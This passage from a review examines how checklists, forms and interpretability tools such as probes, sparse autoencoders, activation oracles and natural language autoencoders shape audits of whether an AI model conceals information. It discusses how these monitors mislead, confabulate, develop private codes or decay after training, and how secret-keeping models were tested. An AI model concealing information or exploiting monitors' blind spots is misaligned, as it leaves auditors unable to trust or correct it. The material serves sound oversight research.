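Suppose the first group assigns 40 cars to the three branches that the second group won't see, 50 to the other three branches and 10 to "all other problems." The second group should then move the 40 cars to "all other problems," for a total of 50. If they move only half of the 40, "all other problems" will get 30 cars and the three branches they can see will get 70 instead of 50, so the omission also makes the listed causes look more common.

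This comparison shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth. The full tree may have led mechanics to overestimate rare causes such as vandalism. Either way, the mechanics' estimates depended on which causes the tree's designer listed. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a cause into two branches made it seem more important. In the refund case, a form with separate fields for "withholds information" and "gives incomplete answers" might therefore make concealment seem more likely than a form that combined them.

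Later experiments found the same tendency, which psychologists call pruning bias. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may be unable to think of the missing causes (availability), may be unsure which causes count as "other" (ambiguity), or may trust the designer to have listed everything important (credibility).

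The two explanations suggest different remedies. An auditor who can't think of other causes needs examples, while one who trusts the form too much needs to know what it leaves out. A blank field for other explanations might not be enough in either case, because the mechanics had a branch for all other problems and still assigned too few cars to it.

### Red flags for fraud

Financial auditors have to assess the risk that a company has deliberately misstated its accounts. Accounting firms often give them a list of "red flags," such as bonuses tied to aggressive sales targets. In 1989, Pincus tested whether a questionnaire based on such a list improved auditors' judgment. According to Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, the questionnaire made no significant difference when the company was honest, but when the company was fraudulent, auditors who used it rated the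 risk of fraud lower than those who did not.

Pincus suggested that auditors who used the questionnaire may have considered fewer relevant facts. They may also have weighed good, neutral and bad signs more evenly, while the other auditors concentrated on the bad ones. An auditor who answers "no" to 15 of 20 questions about warning signs may feel reassured, even if the other five are enough to suggest fraud.

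Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, found a similar effect using a real fraud case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken enforcement action. They asked 69 auditors to assess the risk and plan an audit. Those with a standard risk checklist gave lower risk ratings than those without one. Auditors who received a standard list of audit procedures also designed less effective plans, measured against a benchmark validated by a panel of experts.

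Auditors who gave higher risk ratings did not plan better procedures, but they were more inclined to consult fraud specialists. A checklist that lowers the rating could therefore make auditors less inclined to seek that help.

But Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company. A checklist that lowered every fraud-risk rating by one point would look harmful in their experiment and helpful in an experiment with an honest company. A better measure is how well people tell fraudulent companies from honest ones. Pincus's result is stronger evidence of harm because her questionnaire lowered ratings for the fraudulent company without significantly changing them for the honest one.

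#### Irrelevant facts

Wood tested another explanation, the dilution effect, in which irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones. An auditor may judge a company by how closely it resembles a typical fraudulent firm. An irrelevant fact, such as the number of paid holidays, can weaken that resemblance and make the company seem safer. Wood expected a list of red flags to encourage auditors to judge companies this way.

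She gave 140 auditors with an average of about three years' experience a case about a textbook publisher. Half of them completed a checklist of 19 yes-or-no questions. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on sales goals and the chief executive's family held four of the seven seats on the board. Some auditors also read six irrelevant facts, for example that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays. They all rated the likelihood of fraud from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher):

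| | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk company, with checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| High-risk company, without checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| Low-risk company, with checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Low-risk company, without checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 |

Irrelevant facts lowered checklist users' ratings by an average of 0.63 points and raised the other auditors' ratings by 0.15. Wood concludes that the checklist impaired judgment. Her test counted only differences in the direction she had predicted and gave a p-value of 0.040. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the 5% threshold.

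The averages can also be read more favorably to the checklist. When auditors saw only relevant facts, those with the checklist rated the high-risk company almost a full point higher than those without it. Adding irrelevant facts removed this advantage, but checklist users' ratings were then only 0.1 points lower. Checklist users also left a larger gap between their ratings of the two companies, 1.42 points instead of 0.46 with relevant facts only, and 1.68 instead of 1.23 with irrelevant facts added. Each of the eight groups had only 15 to 20 auditors, so the larger gap could be due to chance. Still, Wood's data do not show that auditors would have judged the high-risk company better without the checklist.

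The result for the high-risk company also conflicts with the two earlier experiments, in which checklists made fraud seem less likely. This may be because the main warning signs in Wood's case, executive pay and family control, had matching questions on her checklist. Whether a checklist helps people or falsely reassures them may depend on whether it covers the warning signs in the case.

### Checklists that helped

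Inexperienced people seem to gain the most from a list. In *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments* (2009), Jean-Lin Seow gave the same case about an invented company to 107 people in Singapore, nearly all of them company directors, and to 119 accounting students. The case contained six facts that pointed to fraud and several irrelevant ones. About half of each group received a list of six red flags, only three of which applied to the company.

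The list helped students identify about 0.6 more of the six relevant facts on average, with the gain mostly among those who scored low on a test of accounting knowledge. Directors identified no more relevant facts with the list than without it. Directors with high test scores seemed to treat more irrelevant facts as relevant when they had the list, but this result fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

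Jean-Lin Seow suggests that the list prompted these directors to search their memories for other signs of fraud, including some that experience had wrongly taught them to suspect. This explanation is plausible, but the result is weak because the list had no direct effect on how likely the directors thought fraud was. The evidence that the list harmed experts is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it helped novices.

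Checklists can also help people plan an investigation. Guoping Liu (2012) asked 154 people with an average of one year's auditing experience to plan how they would question a company's managers about an accounting issue. Those with a detailed checklist planned to ask more questions and speak to more kinds of staff than those with no aid. A short general instruction on how to plan worked about as well, was simpler to use, and led people to plan more checks on what the managers told them.

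Groups may use lists differently from individuals. Alon and Dwyer (2010), in *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, found that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions than individuals, even though they relied on the list less. Someone in a group can raise a point that the list omits and that another member would not have thought of alone. Most audits of AI models involve teams, so experiments on individuals may exaggerate the danger that a list will mislead auditors.

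### Forms that restrict their users

Unlike a paper checklist, software can force people to answer questions in a set order and choose from set options. Poh-Sun Seow compared a more restrictive computerized aid with a less restrictive one in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes* (2011). Users of the more restrictive aid were worse at identifying problems that its questions did not cover.

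Users probably adapted their search to the program's sequence and stopped after its last question, much as Bink may have done with her brain tumor template. Because Poh-Sun Seow's experiment compared two aids, it can't show whether users would have found more problems with no aid. But it suggests that two forms with the same fields can have different effects, depending on how much freedom they give their users.

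A restrictive form can also improve answers to the questions it asks. *The Effects of Decision-Aid Design on Auditor Performance* (Murthy and Wheeler, 2017) studied how financial auditors evaluate internal controls, the safeguards a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. Auditors who saw the questions one at a time evaluated the controls more accurately than those who saw them all at once, but they were less accurate about the overall strength of the system and about what further tests to recommend.

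A company might have one employee approve payments and another check them. Each control could look sound on its own, but the system is weak if the checker reports to the approver. Someone who answers one question at a time may never notice this weakness. In the refund case, an auditor could likewise accept both "pattern found" and "strength: high" as accurate without asking whether the conversations concerned refunds.

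Murthy and Wheeler also gave some auditors many irrelevant questions, and this did not affect their accuracy. Wood's auditors were apparently affected by irrelevant facts, but an irrelevant question may be easier to dismiss because it adds no information about the company. A form with a few unnecessary fields may therefore waste time without distorting the verdict, as long as the writer doesn't fill them with irrelevant findings.

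### Answers that a machine fills in

Unlike a checklist, a filled-in answer gives people a conclusion as well as places to look, which can help. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, gave some financial auditors a statistical model that suggested a risk rating for each client. They distinguished between levels of fraud risk better than auditors with a checklist or no aid. Auditors with an expert system, a program designed to involve them more in reaching the answer, did better still.

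Eining and colleagues were worried that people would ignore good advice. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept bad advice. A simple formula shows how the two are connected:

accuracy with suggestions = q × k + (1 − q) × c

Here q is the share of suggestions that are correct, k is the share of correct suggestions the user keeps, and c is the share of wrong suggestions the user replaces with the right answer. Suppose an auditor judges 75% of conversations correctly without help, keeps 95% of correct suggestions (k = 0.95), and corrects 40% of wrong ones (c = 0.40). The suggestions then improve the auditor's accuracy only if more than about 64% of them are correct (q > 0.64).

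In this example, automation bias is the gap between 75% and 40%. The auditor could have judged many of these conversations correctly but accepted the wrong suggestion. Measuring the gap fairly requires showing people the same cases with and without suggestions, because the cases that a machine gets wrong may also be harder for people.

#### The cost of making people more suspicious

A designer could try to reduce automation bias by warning users that the suggestions may be wrong. But a warning can make people reject correct suggestions too. Suppose it raises the share of wrong suggestions that the auditor corrects from 40% to 60%, and lowers the share of correct ones that the auditor keeps from 95% to 85%:

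| Suggestions that are correct | Auditor's accuracy without a warning | Auditor's accuracy with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| 67% | 77% | 77% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 82.5% |

The warning helps only if fewer than two-thirds of the suggestions are correct, and at 50% even a warned auditor would do better with no suggestions. When more than two-thirds are correct, the warning does more harm than the bias it was meant to reduce. Something similar may have happened with the AI-prefilled X-ray template in Aachen, where most participants distrusted a model that was more accurate than they were.

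Requiring people to justify their decisions does not reliably help them use an aid well. According to Jean-Lin Seow, a 1990 experiment by Ashton found that experienced auditors who knew they would have to justify their decisions did worse when they had an aid. They used their own strategies, which were worse than the one the aid suggested.

A more selective remedy would help people catch wrong answers without making them doubt correct ones. For example, a form could show a few of the conversations behind each suggestion. An auditor who saw that the model had refused to reveal another customer's address could reject the label "concealment" there and still accept it elsewhere. But reading the conversations would take time, and a badly chosen sample could mislead the auditor as much as the label.

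#### Errors of one kind

A tool's overall accuracy can hide errors that all point the same way. Suppose a tool labels 200 conversations and gets 180 right. The 20 it gets wrong are all requests for other customers' addresses, which it labels as concealment. With the same rates as before, and no warning, the results would be:

| | Auditor alone | Auditor with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Other conversations judged correctly, out of 180 | 135 | 171 |
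| Address requests judged correctly, out of 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Total judged correctly, out of 200 | 150 | 179 |

The auditor makes far fewer mistakes overall but wrongly finds concealment in 12 of the address requests instead of 5. These few errors could determine the verdict on the model if it depends on how often the model conceals information. If the developer reported only that the tool was 90% accurate, the auditor could not anticipate these errors.

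Accepting a wrong answer in an experiment shows bias only if the participants had enough information to recognize the error. An auditor who can't see the conversations, and knows only that a tool is right 90% of the time, has good reason to accept its labels. Telling this auditor to think harder would achieve little, because the report contains nothing that would help identify the wrong labels.

### When structure makes decisions worse

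The experiments' results conflict less if we separate finding facts from weighing them. Lists helped students spot relevant facts and helped junior auditors think of questions. Presenting questions one at a time helped auditors evaluate individual controls. Most of the harm appeared when people had to combine many answers into one judgment, such as the likelihood of fraud or the strength of a whole system. Alon and Dwyer's groups are an exception, and Wood's auditors are too on the more favorable reading.

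Wood therefore proposes having a junior auditor complete the checklist and a more experienced manager judge the risk, or having a program calculate an initial rating from the answers. The first option works only if the manager also learns about facts the checklist doesn't cover. The second removes human error in combining the answers, but someone must know how much each answer should count. Accountants can work this out by studying past frauds, but people who audit models have far fewer confirmed cases of concealment to learn from.

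A list is also more likely to cause harm when it omits the deciding fact and its user has no other way to learn of it. Experience only partly protects against this, as the mechanics showed. The danger is probably greatest when every stage of an audit has the same gap. For example, the analyst's tool may have no label for a legitimate refusal, the analyst's form no field for one, and the auditor's checklist no question about one. All three can then lead to the same wrong answer, and the auditor may take the match as confirmation.

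## How model internals are turned into a report, and how accurate the results are

Interpretability tools turn activations into anything from a single number to several paragraphs. The table lists five kinds of tool, ordered from the most fixed output format to the least. The example outputs are invented for a conversation in which the retailer's model refuses to reveal another customer's address.

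| Tool | What the reader sees | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | One score and a threshold | Concealment: 0.83 (threshold 0.70) |
| Logit lens | A list of likely words | sorry, cannot, privacy, address |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labels ranked by strength | Withholding information: 5.4; refunds: 1.2 |
| Activation oracle | A prose answer to the auditor's question | The model is keeping a customer's address private. |
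| Natural language autoencoder | Prose without a question | Customer service exchange; the assistant is about to decline a request for personal details. |

A probe or a list of features resembles Nobel and colleagues' level 2, where a report can contain only predefined entries. An activation oracle is closer to level 1, because the question serves as a heading and the answer is free text. A natural language autoencoder produces something close to a free-text report.

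### Scores and word lists

A probe turns an activation into one score. Researchers collect activations from conversations in which they know whether the model was concealing something, then fit a weight for each number in the activation. For a new activation h, the probe computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where b is a constant. A score above the threshold counts as a detection, so the result fits in a single yes-or-no field. A lower threshold catches more concealment but raises more false alarms, which is a reason to report the score and the threshold along with the verdict.

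A probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect, and it can become outdated if the model's training continues. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still in the activations, and a simple mathematical adjustment recovered it. An auditor could easily mistake a low score from an outdated probe for a sign of honesty.

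The logit lens needs no training. A language model normally converts only its last layer's activation into a prediction of the next word, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an activation from an earlier layer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, kept the 30 most likely words or pieces of words for each activation. Such a list may give clues to what the model will write, but the reader has to guess how the words are connected.

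### Labeled features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a short list of active features. It first gives each feature a strength, which is zero for most of them:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned separately for each feature i. The autoencoder then estimates the original activation by adding the features back together, each multiplied by its strength:

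ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the list of numbers that stands for feature i. Training adjusts the weights, offsets and feature lists to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its estimate. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

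Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4.5), and the autoencoder has three features. They stand for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and will later receive the labels "refunds," "personal data" and "withholding information." With λ = 0.1, two of the possible encodings are:

| | Encoding A | Encoding B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 0 | 3 |
| Personal data | 0 | 4.5 |
| Withholding information | 5.4 | 0 |
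| Estimated activation | (3.24, 4.32) | (3, 4.5) |
| Squared error | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Loss | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Training favors encoding A because it has a lower loss, even though encoding B reproduces the activation exactly. With encoding A, the auditor would see "withholding information" and nothing about personal data. The same activation would look like an ordinary customer inquiry with encoding B.

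Which features are available also depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For one with 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across different starts. Auditors might reach different verdicts on the same model with two equally good autoencoders, just as the mechanics in the fault tree experiment gave different estimates when some branches were missing.

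#### How features get their labels

An autoencoder's loss doesn't require its features to mean anything to a person. A person or a language model usually labels a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and writing down what they have in common (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). An autoencoder can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses language models to write and score the labels.

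A label usually scores well if it predicts where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can do this by naming something that merely tends to accompany what the feature responds to. In the refund case, a feature might respond to any refusal, but its strongest examples might all come from stories about dishonest sellers. The labeler could then write "withholding information", and the auditor would see only that label.

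A feature that looks meaningful may not reflect anything the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders can produce interpretable features from a language model whose weights are still random. Such features presumably reflect patterns in the text.

#### What human raters found

Human raters have often judged labels too generously. In earlier studies, they typically saw only the inputs that activated a unit most strongly and judged whether the label fitted them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, explain that this method ignores inputs that match the label but do not activate the unit. For a unit that detects dogs, the label "animal" would fit every photo the raters saw, even though it also fits thousands of cat photos that do not activate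 the unit.

In one study, researchers tested labels from five automated methods for 200 neurons, the basic units of a network, in two image-recognition models. Online workers marked which images contained the labeled concept, and the researchers compared their answers with the neuron's activity on those images. The average correlation between label and activity ranged from 0.12 to 0.19, depending on the method. Even at 0.19, a label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activity.

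Rater errors probably lowered these figures. Workers were wrong about 13% of the time even for clear concepts such as "lizard." If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, raters with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. The researchers corrected for such errors statistically, but this may not have removed the whole effect. Neurons also often respond to several unrelated things, which a one-concept label can't cover. Sparse autoencoder features tend to be more specific than neurons, so their labels may be more accurate.

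The best of the five methods, which could choose only from a fixed list of concepts, beat two methods in which language models wrote descriptions freely. Oikarinen and colleagues think the free descriptions did worse because they focused on the examples that activated a neuron most strongly, became too specific, and varied in quality. The fixed-list method was also the only one designed to fit the whole range of a neuron's activity, so the result doesn't show that using a fixed list is better in itself.

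### Answers to questions

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model, trained further to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the oracle a prompt that contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question in plain English. After the oracle's second layer, they rescale each activation to match the size of the oracle's own activation at that placeholder, then add the two together. The oracle then answers as it would any other prompt. They trained it on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a model's hidden instructions and yes-or-no questions about a text.

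Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it, so the oracle had to find the word in the activations. It named the word only 21% of the time, though the best earlier interpretability method did so 4% of the time. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

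A correct answer doesn't always come from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested an earlier question-answering method of the same type on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. The paper compared it with an ordinary copy of the model that was given the questions and the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1, both were right 64% of the time. With Ministral, the activation reader scored 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. In further experiments, the reader had different knowledge from the model whose activations it read, and it often answered from its own knowledge instead of that model's.

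This doesn't undermine the secret-word result, because those words couldn't be inferred from the text, but it does matter in the refund case. If the auditor asks whether the model is withholding something, the oracle could infer from the conversation that a refusal is likely and answer "yes" without detecting anything about the model's motives.

### Prose without a question

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that needs no questions. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English text. One model, the describer, turns the activation h into a text z. A second model, the rebuilder, sees only z and produces an estimate ĥ. Training tries to shrink the average squared difference:

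loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training moves the rebuilder's estimate closer to the true activation. The describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better estimates more likely.

Both models begin as copies of the target model and first train on summaries of the text before each activation, written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. In early experiments without this initial training, some describers produced garbled text even as the estimates improved. The summaries were short paragraphs with bold headings, and the describer keeps this style. Its output can therefore look like a level 1 report, although the headings change from one description to the next.

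Researchers usually report the quality of the estimates as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction explained = 1 − (squared error of the estimates / squared error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilder's error is 3, the rebuilder has removed 7 of the 10, a fraction of 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs reached fractions of 0.6 to 0.8.

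Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents readable output as the main advantage over older tools such as sparse autoencoders, which "don't speak for themselves." Prose descriptions can also reveal something nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. An oracle might have found the same thing, but only if someone had asked about Russian, and that question could have prompted the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained some oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10%.

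#### Why false additions go unpunished

The loss compares two activations and never checks the text against the facts. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), and the describer writes one of these texts about a customer whose name and city do not appear in the conversation:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| A customer wants someone else's address. | (3, 3.5) | 0.25 |
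| The same, plus "Her name is Maria." | (3, 3.5) | 0.25 |
| The same, plus "She lives in Leeds." | (3, 3.8) | 0.04 |

The rebuilder doesn't use the name, so the false sentence about Maria doesn't lower the score. The sentence about Leeds is also false, but it improves the score because the rebuilder has learned that cities and addresses tend to go together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a description of a text on Korean historical records. The description named a specific source that fitted the subject but that the text didn't mention.

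Limiting the length of descriptions discourages some useless statements. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every practice summary. The describer at first repeated the sentence every time, but the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of training. Descriptions could contain at most 150 tokens, and the repeated sentence used up some of them without helping the rebuilder tell one activation from another. A false detail can still help the rebuilder do this if it varies with the subject.

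### Claims that survive the reconstruction test

In July 2026, Dingeto measured how much the test depends on individual claims, using an NLA that Anthropic had released for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. He took 1,517 specific claims from its descriptions, replaced each with a false alternative and ran the rebuilder again. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05.

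The score would have been about the same if the other 98% of the claims had been false, but this doesn't show that they were false. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method can miss claims that do matter. In a related check, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%, which is still low.

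The score seems to depend mainly on the general subject. It changed little when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but fell sharply when he masked the content words. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations about three times less accurately than the general subject, so the activations may have lacked many of the details.

Zhang and Turner tested the same weakness by starting an NLA's training on deliberately false summaries. By the end of training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible, down from 21% before the final stage of training. A language model judged the claims, and the experiment used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents.

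One explanation is that the estimates depend mostly on a few true words. Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last word of the text, and even the NLA that started on false summaries tended to quote this word correctly. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing that paragraph ruined the estimates, while removing the other two hardly changed them. An auditor would probably find those other two paragraphs the most interesting.

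The describer and rebuilder can also develop a private code. In Dingeto's experiments with artificial texts, where he knew every fact, all five standard training runs produced false wording that the rebuilder relied on. When he substituted a rebuilder that had not trained with the describer, most of this dependence disappeared. It is less clear how common such codes are in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could paraphrase their descriptions or translate them into French with little loss. These changes would have broken a code based on exact wording. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two released NLAs.

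### Usefulness and confabulation rise together

A description can contain many false claims and still be useful. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues used a language model as three separate judges. One answered questions about the original text using only the description, another checked each claim against the text, and the third looked only for bad writing.

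Using descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the first judge correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about topics, grammar and similar properties. Given ten possible continuations of the text, it picked the right one at least 96% of the time. But the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the same descriptions. For example, a text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, led to a description with three invented names.

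The researchers also trained NLAs on three open models to see how these qualities develop. To measure usefulness, they paired texts that differed in one key detail, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book," and the judge had to say who lent the book. At the start of training, the judge typically gave the correct answer about two to three times as much probability with the right text's description as with the other's. A few hundred updates later, the ratio had risen to between three and 11. Unsupported claims and writing defects also increased over the same training runs.

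An index of these two problems correlated strongly with reconstruction quality, at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Better evidence comes from a version of the method that Lek and colleagues call Flow-NLA. Its rebuilder receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise, which rewards information that the standard loss ignores. The descriptions were about as useful as the standard method's, but the share of unsupported claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73%. Confabulation therefore doesn't have to rise as much as it does in the standard method.

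These percentages may overstate the problem for an auditor. The judge checked claims only against the text, so a correct statement about what the model was planning could count as unsupported. Larger NLAs may also do better. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of the claims about themes from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 were correct, compared with 28% of those about people or other named things and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text.

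### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argued in October that reconstruction is the wrong test of a description, even one without factual errors. A text only has to distinguish an activation from others to make reconstruction possible, much as a fingerprint can identify a suspect without revealing anything about the crime.

They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers thought the model first identified the state as Texas, so they replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento." If the explanation had been wrong, this intervention would probably have failed.

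Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar checks on NLA descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme, a description suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit." They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such results connect an activation to behavior, but deny that they confirm everything in the description. For example, when an NLA describes a model as believing it is being tested, the activation may only reflect that the prompt looks artificial. Their objection is much weaker for a planned rhyme than for a belief or a motive, because the rhyme can be checked against what the model writes.

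Denamganaï turned the distinction between identifying and explaining into an experiment. For 96 conversations with one model and 93 with another, he had a language model write a short true account. It then produced false rivals by changing one or two claims, for example from a trademark to a copyright. A judge ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. He scored each kind by its gain over the result with evidence from the wrong conversation:

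gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (perfect score − score with wrong evidence)

If the wrong evidence gave a score of 50 out of 100, a gain of 12% would mean a score of 56. The language model judge's results were:

| Evidence | Gain in telling the true account from its rivals |
|---|---|
| NLA description | 12% for Qwen, about 25% for Gemma |
| Activation oracle's answer | 19% |
| Logit lens words | At most 7% |
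| Transcript of the conversation | 92–100% |

Readers of the NLA descriptions did much better at picking the right conversation, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. The descriptions therefore worked well for helping readers identify the conversation, but they conveyed few of the details needed to tell a true account from a similar false one. The oracle might have done better in a real audit, because Denamganaï asked it only one general question, whereas an auditor could ask about trademarks directly.

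An auditor can usually read the transcript, so the more important test is whether a report reveals something the transcript doesn't. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A probe could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and the judge recovered little from any of the three text outputs. Here the probe, which works like a single fixed field in a report, preserved information that the prose lost, but only because the researcher already knew what to look for.

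### Longer training and fewer false claims

More training doesn't reliably solve these problems. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed 12 training runs on the open model Qwen3-8B, using tests that resemble parts of an audit. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. Over the next 400, the descriptions became better at revealing secret words but worse at indicating how the model had solved a math problem or when a book was written. Reconstruction kept improving, so a developer who tracked only reconstruction would have missed the decline.

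One task was again to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and scores on it stopped improving early. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information of this kind. Denamganaï's probe result suggests that the information may be there but the describer leaves it out. The two studies used different models and questions, so both explanations could be right.

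The November study also has some of the best evidence that descriptions can add something. Qwen3-8B usually predicted a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model may gain less from the descriptions.

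Bazzani and Mossing then rewarded true claims and penalized false ones, again using a language model as judge. Fifty rounds at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Applying the same kind of reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA rewarded for accuracy throughout training described an "academic event" in a "likely university setting." The second description is more accurate, but an auditor would learn less from it. Counting false claims favors vague descriptions, much as scoring completeness favors filling in every field.

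### Missing relations and invented ones

A feature list and a prose description tend to mislead readers in different ways. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's model about a refund and also wants a neighbor's address. In one conversation, the model explains the refund policy and withholds the address. In another, it gives out the address and withholds the policy. A sparse autoencoder could produce the same list for both:

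| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Withholding information | 5.1 |
| Refunds | 3.4 |
| Home addresses | 3.2 |

Every entry is correct, but the list leaves out what the model withheld, which the auditor needs to know. An auditor looking for hidden refund rights will probably wrongly assume that the first two entries are related. A more specific feature, such as "refusing to share personal data," would prevent this mistake, but only if the autoencoder had learned one and someone had labeled it correctly.

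An NLA can produce a sentence describing the connection, and the description is sometimes correct. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer in advance and used it instead of the calculator's result. A separate analysis of how features influenced the answer supported this account. A list containing both numbers would not have shown which one the model used, or why.

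But a describer can just as easily write that the model "is withholding the refund policy" when the activation contains only the general themes of refunds and refusal. The sentence fits the subject, and the rebuilder may produce the same estimate whether the sentence mentions the policy or the address. Because the sentence states the connection, the auditor has less reason to check it. With the list, an auditor who asks what the model withheld can at least see that the answer is missing.

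A probe could check such a sentence if the activation reliably contained the relevant information. Dingeto proposes training the target model itself to keep chosen content easy to read. On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, a separate probe ranked true claims above false ones with an accuracy of 0.96 after this training and 0.82 without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When an adversary rewrote the descriptions to be false while still allowing the activation to be reconstructed well, the probe's accuracy was 0.95 with the training and 0.51 without it. However, the developer has to choose the content before training, so the check would catch a false claim about refunds only if the developer had chosen refunds.

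## Human auditors and users given explanations of a model

Lek and colleagues, Denamganaï, and Bazzani and Mossing used language models to judge NLA descriptions. Studies with people are rarer, partly because they cost more. In some, auditors looked for a behavior planted in a model. In others, students or online workers predicted a model's answers, checked its work, or tried a tool for examining its internals.

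### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, define explanation utility as the gain in people's ability to predict what a model will do:

explanation utility = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share of correct predictions without it

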